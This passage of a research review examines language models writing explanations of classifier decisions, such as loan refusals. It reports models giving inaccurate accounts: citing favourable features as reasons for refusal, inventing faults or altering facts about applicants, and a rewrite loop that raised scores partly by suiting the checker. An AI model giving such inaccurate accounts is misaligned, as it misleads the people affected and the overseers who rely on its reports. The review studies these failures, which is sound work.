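They then gave four language models tables in which every sign was reversed. A reversed table might show that a student's past failures made a pass more likely. If the models copied these tables faithfully, the researchers expected about 4 per cent of the signs in their accounts to match the original tables. Between 15 and 31 per cent did, depending on the model. The models had never seen the original tables, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that they were replacing unreasonable claims with reasonable ones. In this experiment, common sense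 happened to match the original table. If a classifier really has learned something odd, a model that makes the same correction will hide it from the reader.

Another test was meant to detect bad reasoning using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". But the reasons given in stories from reversed tables did not consistently have higher perplexity than those from correct tables. For two of the four models they had lower perplexity, so a capable model can apparently write a plausible-sounding reason for either direction.

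### Four hundred refusals and five models

Van den Bulck and colleagues examined whether such errors affect some groups more than others. Besides the German loan applications, they used a survey of Saudi employees, the records of Portuguese secondary school students, and American data on law students and the bar exam. For each dataset they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and took 100 people for whom it had predicted a bad outcome. The German applicants were refused credit. The researchers made up the decisions for the other datasets: employees predicted to resign lost a promotion, students predicted to fail had to take remedial classes, and law school applicants predicted to fail the bar exam were rejected.

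The classifiers never used protected attributes, such as sex, age, race or health, and the prompts included this fact. Five language models explained every decision under three conditions: with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, with them left out, and with one of them swapped, for example by changing a woman to a man with the same work record. Any difference between groups that remains when the attributes are hidden must come from the rest of the profile. Swapping one attribute and keeping everything else the same shows whether the label itself causes a difference.

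These are the results with the attributes shown, in per cent:

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

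In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the narrative attributed the refusal to a feature that had favoured the applicant. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". The two small models did this with 51 to 59 per cent of favourable features, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This makes the small models' scores worse than they look. The published rates imply that about 40 per cent of the listed features were favourable, so a writer who ignored the signs and blamed every feature would score about 60 per cent. GPT-4o mini scored 71.2 per cent, only about 11 points higher.

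All five models did best, or nearly so, on feature values, the only part of the narrative that applicants can check. Applicants know how long a loan they asked for, but not whether their credit history raised or lowered the score. They may be more likely to believe a letter's account of that effect if the letter gets the facts about them right. The study had no human readers, so this is a guess.

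### When expectations override the table

The clearest group difference comes from the Saudi employees. One to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of resignation in every case where it appeared. In 37 of 39 narratives, GPT-4o mini wrote that it raised the risk, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

GPT-4o mini made this mistake for both men and women, but 53 per cent of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 per cent of the men. As a result, it gave the correct direction for the most important feature to only 37 per cent of women, against 70 per cent of men. The gap by age was about as large, with 34 per cent for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 per cent for older ones.

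For age, swapping the labels confirmed the explanation. When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older, accuracy fell only from 34 to 32 per cent. Their work record caused the low accuracy, so hiding their age from the model would not have helped.

In the German loan cases, the same model also tended to put the checking account first, regardless of where the SHAP table ranked it. The account was actually the top feature for 57 per cent of men but only 38 per cent of women, so the model identified the top feature correctly more often for men (90 per cent) than for women (65 per cent).

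A language model's expectations can be a poor guide to what a classifier has learned, which adds to the harm they do. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this on two credit models trained on 39,239 American loans. They asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the four most important of 24 features for each applicant, without showing them the attribution. Depending on the pairing of language model and credit model, an average of 6 to 23 per cent of the chosen features were among the real top four. Random picks would get about 17 per cent, and three of the six pairings did worse. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 18 to 52 per cent.

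When the prompt included the ranking, the language models made only one copying error in 3,000 outputs, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a feature's name. This suggests that language models can read an attribution well enough but go wrong when they have to explain why a feature mattered. The results are only loosely comparable with those from Antwerp, because Geng and colleagues asked only for lists of feature names, without sentences or the signs of their effects, and did not test the small models that made most of the mistakes in Antwerp.

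### Reasons invented to fit a refusal

In a third of the student cases, the three largest attributions all pointed towards passing. This can happen because SHAP values are measured from the average score, while the decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the invented lender refused anyone at 0.25 or above, instead of 0.50. An applicant whose three features took 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 off the average of 0.30 would score 0.26 and be refused, even though every feature counted in their favour. For the Portuguese students, the threshold was a 10 per cent risk of failing.

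A truthful explanation would say that little counted against the student and that the school was acting on a small risk. The prompts included both the student's risk and the threshold, so the language models had the information to write this. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large instead cited faults, writing to students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

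Students in poor health received more of the invented faults because 44 per cent of them were in this position, compared with 25 per cent of other students. When the prompt left out health, Ministral's sign accuracy was 56 per cent for students in poor health and 75 per cent for the rest. Mistral Large's was 83 per cent and 92 per cent.

GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. In explanations for Saudi employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced their real answer with "limited", the most common answer among approved employees, an error the employees themselves would recognize.

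Hiding the protected attributes made the substitutions more common, occurring in 20 out of 38 cases compared with 6. Value accuracy for women fell from 95.6 to 84.2 per cent. Van den Bulck and colleagues don't explain why a model invents more facts about an employee's job offers when the employee's sex, age and health are hidden.

They found 19 significant group differences in faithfulness, all in the three cheaper models. They write that all 19 follow the principle of the plausible falsehood, but their own table lists the mechanism for six as "unclear". Some of those six concern the order of features and have no obvious connection with justifying a refusal. The work-experience case is much better supported than the general claim.

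### Disclaimers and tone

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups, but it accounted for half of the 34 group differences in the features that narratives mentioned. Most of these involved a disclaimer. In the law school cases, it sometimes told applicants that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". When the prompt included race, 38 per cent of non-white applicants received such an assurance, compared with 12 per cent of white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10 per cent, so the label caused the difference.

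The assurance was correct in that the classifier had used neither attribute, but it takes up space in a text limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 28.0 per cent of the secondary features (those outside the top three) when race was hidden and 14.7 per cent when it was shown.

The loss was smaller than these percentages suggest. The law data had only three secondary features, so the 50 non-white applicants received 22 mentions in total instead of 42, a loss of less than half a feature each. Every one of Claude's law narratives included the top three features. Some applicants might value the assurance more than a remark about their grades, although others might wonder why the letter mentioned race at all.

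GPT-4o mini's comments on health are more serious because many were false. It mentioned health to 27.9 per cent of students in poor health and 1.8 per cent of the others. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that the student's health affected the outcome, although the model had been told in the prompt that the classifier did not use it. Sign accuracy does not detect this error because it covers only the top three features. A narrative can get all three right and still attribute the refusal to something the classifier did not use.

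The differences in tone were slight. Van den Bulck and colleagues counted positive and negative words from a standard list and calculated:

tone = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, and relabelling girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. Among the narrative words that appear on the word list, about 72 per cent were positive for girls and 68 or 69 per cent for boys. The label does affect the score, but a student reading one letter is unlikely to notice the difference. The word list was also designed for product reviews and counts "risk" as negative, though the credit narratives could hardly avoid the word.

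### Better models, critics and automatic checks

The simplest remedy is to use a better model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made too few errors to detect group differences in faithfulness with groups of about 50 people. When the researchers also hid the protected attributes, these two models showed no significant differences of any kind.

Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that poorer institutions will give their applicants worse explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 to 25 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, but a 250-word letter from Sonnet probably still costs less than a cent. Privacy seems the bigger obstacle. A lender that doesn't want to send applicants' records to another company has to run a model on its own computers, and the small models that make this easy are the ones that invent reasons. The available models also improve with time, and GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024,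 more than two years before the study.

Another remedy is to check and rewrite the narrative. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 narratives, about 30 of which contained at least one error in value, sign or rank. An extractor recorded each narrative's claims, a program compared them with the SHAP table, and the language model rewrote the faulty narratives using a list of the features with errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two.

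Claude could work out the corrections from the table, but other models did better when a critic spelled them out. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 14 narratives faulty when given the short list of errors and 5 when given explicit instructions. Fixed rules were enough to write these instructions. Claude left 8 narratives faulty with a rule-based critic and 9 with a critic that used a language model.

He and Martens also added a critic for coherence, which asked for smoother transitions and a more logical flow. With Claude, 28 of 100 narratives were then faulty in one version of the system and 25 in the other, which undid almost all of the improvement. The critic's requests to group similar features changed their order of importance, and it sometimes suggested reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. It had no instruction to preserve the information in the SHAP table. Anyone who edits an explanation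 only for readability could introduce the same errors.

The gains from the loop that worked need some qualification because the same extractor gave the feedback and marked the results. He and Martens found that some of the narratives still marked as faulty were arguably correct but hard to read, because they described features as "slightly" or "marginally" important. Claude sometimes improved its score by replacing such words with phrases like "the second most impactful factor", which are easier for the extractor to interpret, and probably for readers too. But the study's formula also treats a missing value as correct, so a rewrite could improve the score by deleting a wrong number. The researchers reviewed the narratives that failed, but not the far larger number that passed.

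Combining the notes of five different extractors by majority vote reduced the faulty narratives to one in the best case, but the vote still failed on some ambiguous sentences. In 18 failures that He and Martens examined, most of the extractors had misread the text, and in four of those all five had.

A lender could also withhold any narrative that fails a check. Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding narratives with low grades and showing the ordinary SHAP graph instead. This works only if the grader is reliable, and theirs made mistakes on one set of mushroom explanations. In the SHAP table, a lack of odour made a mushroom more likely to be classed as poisonous. The narrative reported this correctly, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made the grader overcautious. The error may equally have come from an assumption that odourless mushrooms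 are harmless, which would be the same mistake that the Antwerp models made as writers.

For this reason, it seems safer to leave the comparison to a program. Code can check with certainty whether two signs match or whether a feature's name exists. A language model still has to identify the sign a sentence expresses, but it can do this without seeing the table or being asked whether the claim is reasonable.

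### A perfect score and untested advice

Even a perfect checker would show only that a narrative matches the attribution. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the SHAP table is correct. The attributions in the loan system described earlier ranked an applicant's previous default near the bottom, so a narrative that left out the default would still score perfectly on value, sign and rank.

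The scores also don't measure what a narrative adds to the SHAP table. Van den Bulck and colleagues asked the language model for the three main features, but also required it to tell applicants what to do next. A SHAP table only compares an applicant with the average, so it does not contain that advice.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave advice anyway to the German applicant with the 48-month loan. It called a much shorter loan, "ideally closer to 18 months", the most effective step. It also suggested asking for less than 5,096 Deutschmarks and building up the checking account balance. This narrative scored 100 per cent for value, sign and rank.

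Some of the advice may be right, but the loan amount was not among the three features with SHAP values in the prompt, so the language model had no evidence of whether the amount had raised or lowered this applicant's risk. Having no checking account lowered the risk that the classifier predicted, so closing the account might have helped as much as putting money into it. Van den Bulck and colleagues do not report rerunning the classifier with an 18-month term to see whether it would have approved the loan.

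## Turning a predicted probability into words

A refusal letter can name the right features, with the right signs and in the right order, and still give the applicant the wrong idea of the risk. Suppose the lender's model puts the risk of default at 0.55, but the letter says that default is "likely" or that the applicant is "high risk". An and colleagues deliberately had a language model soften scam warnings, but wording can also distort the risk without anyone intending it. The writer picks a word that seems to fit the number, and the reader turns that word back into a number, which may be far from 0.55.

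Psychologists call words such as "likely" verbal probabilities. They suit evidence too vague for an exact figure. But in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por warn of an "illusion of communication", in which people assume everyone else understands the words as they do.

### How language models word a known probability

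Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine language models as writers. They simulated the predictions, so they knew the right answers. Each prediction came from a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. They set its mode m, the peak of the curve, which they treated as the likelihood of the event, and a hypothetical sample size k, which makes the curve narrower as it grows. These convert into the distribution's usual parameters:

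α = m(k − 2) + 1

β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1

Combining ten modes from 0.05 to 0.95 with ten sample sizes from 50 to 950 gave 100 distributions. One of the modes is 0.55, the refused applicant's score. At that mode, a sample size (k) of 50 gives an α of 27.4 and a β of 22.6, and about 95 per cent of the distribution's values fall between 0.41 and 0.68. When k is 950, the same share falls between 0.52 and 0.58.

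The researchers drew 100 values from each distribution, to imitate a classifier that repeats a prediction with parts of its network switched off at random. They put the values in a prompt with one of six scenarios, ranging from cancer diagnosis to restaurant recommendations. The language model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" through "about as likely as not" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". They repeated every request ten times at each of ten temperature settings, which control how random the model's output is.

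Consistency is the share of pairs among the ten repeats in which the phrases match. If a model answers "likely" nine times and "unlikely" once, 36 of the 45 pairs match and it scores 0.80. Calibration compares predictions that received different phrases. A pair earns one point if the stronger phrase went with the higher mode, half a point if the modes were equal, and nothing if the phrases were the wrong way round:

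calibration = (points / pairs) × log(phrases used) / log(7)

For uncertainty, the researchers used k in place of the mode.

| Language model | Likelihood calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty calibration | Uncertainty consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
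| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

High consistency is easy to get, since a model that answers "likely" to everything scores 1.00. The calibration score is higher when a model puts its phrases in the right order and uses a wider range of them, but it doesn't measure whether each phrase suits its number. A model could call everything from 0.35 to 0.85 "likely" and still keep its phrases in perfect order. Choosing among all seven phrases at random would score about 0.50, and using three phrases in perfect order would score 0.56, so Mistral's 0.51 could mean either guesswork or caution.

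Correct wording can even lower the score. The seven likelihood phrases match the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities below 1 per cent and "virtually certain" for those above 99, and none of the ten modes is that extreme. A program that followed the IPCC's scale exactly would therefore use five of the seven phrases and score 0.83, well below GPT-5.4's score.

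To see whether the models' wording overstated or understated the probability, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared each probability with the midpoint of the published range for the phrase the model chose. All nine models overstated it on average. GPT-5.4 did so by 0.01, with a typical error of 0.08 in either direction. For seven other models, the typical error was between 0.24 and 0.41. If "likely" covers 0.66 to 0.90, its midpoint is 0.78, so a model that described the 0.55 loan score as "likely" would overstate it by 0.23.

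The models might have struggled to summarize 100 raw values, so the researchers also ran a version that stated m and k in the prompt. Stating them did not improve calibration for any model, which suggests that the models have difficulty choosing the word. That version is also the closest to a loan letter, where the language model usually receives a single score.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that current language models are not reliable enough to communicate risk on their own. This conclusion is too broad when applied to likelihood, because GPT-5.4 did very well and six of the other eight models have only four to eight billion parameters. But a lender that keeps its applicants' records in-house may have to rely on small models like these.

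No model did well on uncertainty. They mostly answered "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the spread of the values. The scoring was part of the problem, because the spread depends on the mode as well as on k. Values around 0.05 with k at 50 are spread about as widely as values around 0.55 with k at 200. When the researchers scored the answers by variance instead, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57. That is still poor, and an applicant reading its letter would have little idea how certain the 0.55 was.

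Language models interpret these words roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at 37. A model that followed its own definitions would therefore use "likely" for higher probabilities than people do, and so understate the risk to readers. The models in the other study overstated the risk, so how a model defines a word is a poor guide to how it will use it.

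### Three ways to say 0.55

Even a perfectly chosen word has to survive the reader. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, published the results of an online quiz in which people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 respondents. Three of the phrases could plausibly appear in the refused applicant's letter:

| Wording | Median reading (per cent) | Middle 80 per cent of readings |
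|---|---|---|
| "You are likely to default" | 75 | 60 to 85 |
| "The chance that you will default is about even" | 50 | 50 to 50 |
| "There is a realistic possibility that you will default" | 60 | 25 to 80 |

"Likely" seems a natural word for anything above one half, yet about nine in ten respondents put it at 60 per cent or more, so nearly every applicant would think the lender had judged them a worse risk than it had. Almost everyone reads "about even" as the same number, which is slightly too low. That number is also the lender's limit, so the refusal would look like a coin toss.

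The median reading of "realistic possibility" is close to the truth, but that is little help to an individual reader. An applicant who takes it to mean 25 per cent will wonder why the lender turned down someone who would probably repay, while one who takes it to mean 80 per cent may not bother to apply elsewhere. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the phrase means 40 to 50 per cent in British official usage, which is below the median reading. "Better than even" would serve the applicant best. Its median reading was 60 per cent, and the middle 80 per cent of readings ran from 51 to 65.

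The respondents were volunteers, mostly well-educated native speakers of English, who saw the phrases without any context. Context can greatly change the probability people assign to a phrase. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. This may be because even a 10 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche is alarmingly high. A lender whose customers rarely default might use "likely" the same way.

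"High risk" is worse, because it combines a probability with a judgement about what probability is acceptable. Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues (2017), in *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, asked 27 people what would count as a high risk of cancer for them. The answers ranged from 0.5 to 60 per cent, and over half could not clearly explain their choice.

Officials who work with risk labels also interpret them in their own ways. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, gave 309 American judges, probation officers and other court staff a description of a 15-year-old on a first arrest, with a risk label from "low" to "very high". On its own, the label was not significantly related to whether they would send the boy to a residential facility. Their own estimates of his chance of reoffending were, and those estimates rose with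 the label. The researchers had excluded another 221 people for failing attention checks, including 123 who gave the wrong risk level or skipped the question, so some readers may not take in the label.

### Printing the number beside the word

Budescu and colleagues had 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent, but a quarter of the readers estimated it at below 70 per cent.

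Showing some participants a numerical range next to each term cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent. It also narrowed the range that people considered compatible with "likely" from 30 percentage points to 23. Narrower printed ranges helped further. Among people who saw numbers, those given the IPCC's wide ranges allowed 32 points for "likely", and those given a range only 10 points wide allowed 19.

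The effect was larger in an experiment by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, with 924 people and sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = width shared by both ranges / width from the lowest to the highest value in either

For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover, so the reader scores 53 per cent. The average score was 32 per cent for people who saw only words and 66 per cent for those who saw the range in brackets. A link to a table of definitions raised the average to only 39 per cent, and a box that appeared under the mouse pointer raised it to only 40. About half of the people offered these aids never used them. A lender that defines its terms on a separate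 page should expect similar results.

The brackets also made readers' best estimates vary less, especially for "very likely" and "very unlikely". Still, 66 per cent is a modest score, since readers could have scored 100 by copying the printed range. Some evidently kept to their own sense of the word. Another limitation is that the experiment tested readers' understanding of what the authors meant, and an applicant might understand what the lender means by 55 per cent without believing it.

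### Fixed scales for risk words

Several organizations have adopted fixed scales that assign a range of probabilities to each word. A lender could do the same and would not need a language model for this step. A few lines of code can look up the score and return the same word for the same score, whatever the letter is about.

The lender would first have to choose a scale. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66 to 100 per cent at the IPCC, 66 to 90 at the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90 at NATO. In American intelligence reports, it means 55 to 80. The loan score of 0.55 is therefore at the bottom of the American range for "likely", but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale.

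Readers bring their usual meaning of "likely" to all of these scales, so the choice of scale also affects which way they err. Budescu's group found that people took the IPCC's terms to be closer to 50 per cent than intended, and a summary for the IPCC (2016) reports the same result for every sample in a later international study. But Wintle and colleagues found that people read "likely" as more extreme than the American definition. Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions, because readers' typical best estimates for the word differed much less than the two findings suggest. The median was 67 per cent among Budescu's readers who were given no numbers, and the mean was 73 per cent among Wintle's.

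A scale that departs too far from ordinary usage can mislead almost everyone. European guidelines for medicines call a side effect "common" if it affects 1 to 10 per cent of patients. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) report in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* that people in earlier studies took the word to mean 58.7 per cent on average. They also asked four chatbots, whose average answers ranged from 16.5 to 65.5 per cent. A patient who asks a chatbot what the word on a leaflet means may therefore get another wrong number. An applicant who asks a chatbot to explain a refusal letter could have the same problem if the lender uses its own definitions.

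Fixed scales also lose information, including what matters most to a refused applicant. The IPCC's "about as likely as not" covers 33 to 66 per cent, so it would describe both an applicant the invented lender approves at 0.35 and one it refuses at 0.65. An applicant who reduced the risk from 0.55 to 0.45 would go from refusal to approval with no change in wording. A scale with a boundary at 0.50 would fix this, but it would make 0.49 and 0.51 sound like different kinds of case.

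Printing the number keeps this information, although a bare number may not mean much either. Almost all of Usher-Smith's participants said at first that their cancer risk was low, and one, relieved at the figure, then asked, "is it a low number?" The refused applicant needs something to compare the 55 per cent with, and the lender can give both the average of 30 per cent among all applicants and the limit of 50 per cent at which it refuses a loan. The lender also shouldn't imply more precision than the model has. With a model as poorly calibrated as Pratama and Tseng's, it would be more honest to print "roughly 45 to 65 per cent" than "55", even though the range extends below the limit.

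## Templates, rewritten text and the model's own account

A program can look up the right word for a probability and print the number beside it, but the letter must also include reasons, which can come from three sources. A template can list the largest entries of the attribution, or a language model can rewrite those entries as fluent prose. If the classifier is a language model, it can also explain its own decision without any attribution.

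Checking signs and ranks against a table, as in the loan studies, doesn't work for a model's own explanation, because the explanation isn't written from one. Prediction tests, which measure simulatability, work for templates, rewritten text and the model's own explanation.

### Ten readers and 200 texts

In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison on two text classifiers built on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted news articles into four topics. They computed the attributions with Integrated Gradients, which uses the classifier's gradients to calculate each word's contribution, as the method in the scam study does.

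Ten people with degrees in computational linguistics, but little or no experience of explanation methods, read texts, each shown with one explanation, and guessed which label BERT had chosen. The explanation was a template sentence, a paragraph by GPT-3.5 or a heatmap that coloured the words by their attributions. For the reviews, it could also be a set of words that a separately trained model had extracted. Seven people judged each of the 80 reviews and 120 articles. They also rated from 1 to 7 how helpful the explanation was and how easy it was to understand.

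| Texts | Explanation | Correct guesses (per cent) | Correct guesses when BERT was wrong (per cent) | Helpfulness | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Heatmap | 90.8 | 74.5 | 4.73 | 4.35 |
| Reviews | Extracted words | 85.9 | 58.4 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Reviews | Template | 87.5 | 63.9 | 4.46 | 4.67 |
| Reviews | GPT-3.5 | 94.1 | 84.7 | 5.80 | 5.88 |
| News | Heatmap | 79.8 | 70.2 | 5.26 | 5.02 |
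| News | Template | 79.5 | 69.4 | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| News | GPT-3.5 | 77.6 | 64.5 | 5.63 | 5.77 |

The researchers deliberately chose texts so that BERT got a quarter of the reviews and 47 per cent of the articles wrong. A reader who ignored the explanation and always gave the correct label would have scored 75 per cent on the reviews and 53 per cent on the articles. Readers scored higher than this with every format, so they probably learned something from each. But nobody guessed BERT's label without an explanation, and people may also misjudge the reviews that BERT gets wrong, so we can't tell from the study how much they learned.

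To fill the templates, a program searched the attributions for single words and short runs of words with high values, joined up neighbours and kept the best candidates. It then put them into sentences such as "The most salient features are ...". It took less than two minutes to do this for 25,000 reviews on an ordinary processor. The researchers measured how much of the attribution a sentence reported:

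coverage = total attribution of the words mentioned / total attribution of all words

Both totals are sums of absolute values. In the refused loan example, the three values are 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05, so a sentence that names the term and the balance covers 0.30 out of 0.35, or 86 per cent.

Feldhus and colleagues call the templates "faithful by design". They count a text as unfaithful to the attribution if it cites words that aren't in the input or gets the direction of a word's effect wrong. The template program could make neither mistake, because it copied words from the input and chose them by their attribution values. The templates could still misdescribe BERT's reasoning if the attributions from Integrated Gradients were wrong.

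Readers still found the templates less helpful than GPT-3.5's paragraphs or heatmaps. The templates' sentences were repetitive and didn't explain why a word might matter. Eight of the ten readers also filled in a questionnaire with a five-point scale. They wanted associations and context added to the templates (4.00) and had little interest in numeric scores (2.63). They rated the templates more concise than GPT-3.5's paragraphs (4.00 versus 2.38).

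GPT-3.5 received every word of the text with its attribution score in brackets, and it made mistakes that the template program could not. It changed "good premise" to "bad premise" in one review. In a business article, it called "group" and "growth" important, although they had some of the lowest scores. A negative score meant that a word counted against the label BERT had chosen, but GPT-3.5 misinterpreted these scores for 27.5 per cent of the reviews, often because it treated them as negative sentiment.

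Readers predicted BERT's labels for reviews best from these paragraphs, which seems odd. One likely reason is that the prompt to GPT-3.5 included BERT's label. The researchers deleted the label and its close synonyms from the output, but a remark such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still gives it away. GPT-3.5 also expressed doubt about 55 per cent of the reviews that BERT had misclassified and 23 per cent of the misclassified news articles. Reviews have only two possible labels, so a reader who notices the doubt can switch to the other one. Doubt is less useful when there are four topics to choose from, which fits GPT-3.5's last place on the news articles.

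Readers weren't good at noticing when the paragraphs hadn't helped them. Those who guessed wrong after reading GPT-3.5's text still rated its helpfulness 3.94 on reviews and 4.40 on news. The templates got 2.85 and 3.34 from readers who guessed wrong.

Feldhus and colleagues also trained a language model to guess BERT's label from the explanation alone. For reviews, it was right 94 per cent of the time with templates and 81 per cent with GPT-3.5's text, the reverse of the human result. But the comparison looks uneven. GPT-3.5's percentages fit the 80 reviews and 120 articles from the human study, which included many misclassified texts. The templates' percentages are impossible with so few texts, so they must come from a different set.

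### Quoted sentences and fluent rewrites

A fairer test of rewriting would give the template and the language model the same evidence. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, but they studied question answering rather than classification and used a language model, GPT-5 mini, in place of human readers. Their test had 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage, and some of the questions had no answer in the passage.

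One of three small language models answered the first question in a pair. An attribution method based on SHAP then identified the sentence that had influenced the answer most, and the most influential word in that sentence. GPT-5 mini predicted the same model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The gain is the difference in the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

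| Explanation | Gain for Llama 3 8B | Gain for Mistral 7B | Gain for Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template with the top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Rewrite by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

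For Llama, the template with the top sentence corrected 265 predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 204 out of 1,204. The rewrite corrected 57 and made 37 wrong, a net gain of 20. GPT-4o mini produced the rewrite under instructions to write one concise sentence and add no facts, so it used the same evidence and made the text more fluent. Hong and Roth conclude that information matters more than fluency.

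The prompts suggest that part of the difference arose because some templates quoted sentences from the passage, which GPT-5 mini could not otherwise see. One quoted sentence stated that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805. The rewrite kept only the patent. The quotation would therefore be more useful for predicting an answer about 1804, regardless of what had influenced the model's answer.

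This can't be the whole explanation, because the template that quoted the same sentence and added its top word gained only about half as much for Llama. A randomly chosen sentence gained just 4.5 points for Llama, so the attribution picked out useful text. But the gain depends heavily on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini, the top sentence gained only 3.9 points and the rewrite 0.6.

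Step-by-step reasoning did best with both predictors, but most of the information it gave was about the passage rather than the model. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers, its predictions improved 79 to 98 per cent as much as they did with the second model's own reasoning. In one example, GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would give a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5 mini correctly changed its prediction to "no answer". Any careful reader of the passage would have given the same answer, so the example shows little about this particular model.

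They also trained a small student model to imitate each of the three models, with or without the explanations as extra training data. Training on the sentence templates changed the student's accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, while training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. An explanation that helps a predictor when included in the prompt may therefore teach nothing lasting about how the model behaves.

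The same researchers' earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did include human participants. It used 50 yes-or-no questions with seven follow-up questions each, and GPT-4's explanations improved participants' predictions of its answers. In parallel tests with AI predictors, reasoning before the answer was no more useful than an explanation written afterwards. Reasoning raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by 15, while explanations written afterwards raised them by 32 and 16. These were general knowledge questions with no hidden passage, so there was less for the reasoning to reveal.

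### Classifiers that explain themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers the best case for a model's own explanations. It tested 18 language models as classifiers, and each model gave an answer and an explanation. The models made yes-or-no decisions about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving, people's incomes and bank marketing. They also decided whom a vehicle should hit in a moral dilemma.

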